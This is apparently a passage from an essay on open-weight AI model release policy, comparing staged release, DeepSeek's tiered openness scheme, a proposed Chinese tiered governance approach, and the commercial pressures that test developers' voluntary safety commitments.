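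A developer can also stop at an early stage of release. According to The Next Web, Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of Anthropic's cyber models to find and fix flaws, but does not give them the weights. This keeps the models under Anthropic's control, but it does not help a team that has to keep its data on its own machines. To judge such a scheme, outsiders would need to know how many flaws the participants fixed and how many legitimate defenders were turned away.

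### Tiered openness

Staged release determines when people get access to a model. Under tiered openness, how much access they get depends on how dangerous the model is, and the most dangerous models may never become downloadable. DeepSeek's policy combines the two, since its middle tier requires the company to consider a staged release.

Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. In DeepSeek's lowest tier, by contrast, being weaker than an existing open model counts in favour of release. The stricter approach does not rely on competitors' decisions, but it would slow the release of many harmless models unless there were a simple way to exempt them.

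Chinese officials may be moving towards a national system of tiered release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which companies would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier capabilities to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models within China. Companies could not publish the weights of the models in this last group, because people in other countries could then download them.

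Developers using any system of tiers have to measure how capable a model could become in each risk area after modification, and how easily people could run it. They also need a fixed reference point. Comparisons with other models are easy to make and useful for sorting candidates, but showing that a level of risk is acceptable requires an estimate of the harm, which is much harder to make and depends on how well defenders are prepared.

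### When commitments cost money

Voluntary policies may not hold up well under commercial pressure. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says it is unclear whether companies will strictly keep their own safety commitments, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A developer that holds back a model may lose users to a competitor that does not. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

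DeepSeek's moving tiers reduce this pressure. Once a competitor has published something more capable in a risk area, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area and faces fewer obstacles to release. The drawback is that the least careful leading developer can set the standard for the others.

Commercial pressure can also push a company to withhold weights. If a model is available only through DeepSeek's interface, customers have to pay DeepSeek instead of running it themselves or renting it from another host. DeepSeek could therefore benefit financially from a finding that the safety margin is too small, even if the finding is correct. Giving outsiders access to the margin analysis would help expose both unsafe releases and unnecessary refusals to release.

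Commercial interests may also shape positions in the public debate. Axios notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. It also notes that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". Amodei responds that he has never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition. Many of the letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI earn money by hosting open models.

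These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. A company's commitments are easier to believe after it has given something up to keep them. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Both are closed developers, and both decisions concerned training. The comparable test for an open-weight developer would be to withhold a finished model that its users were waiting for and let an outsider see why.
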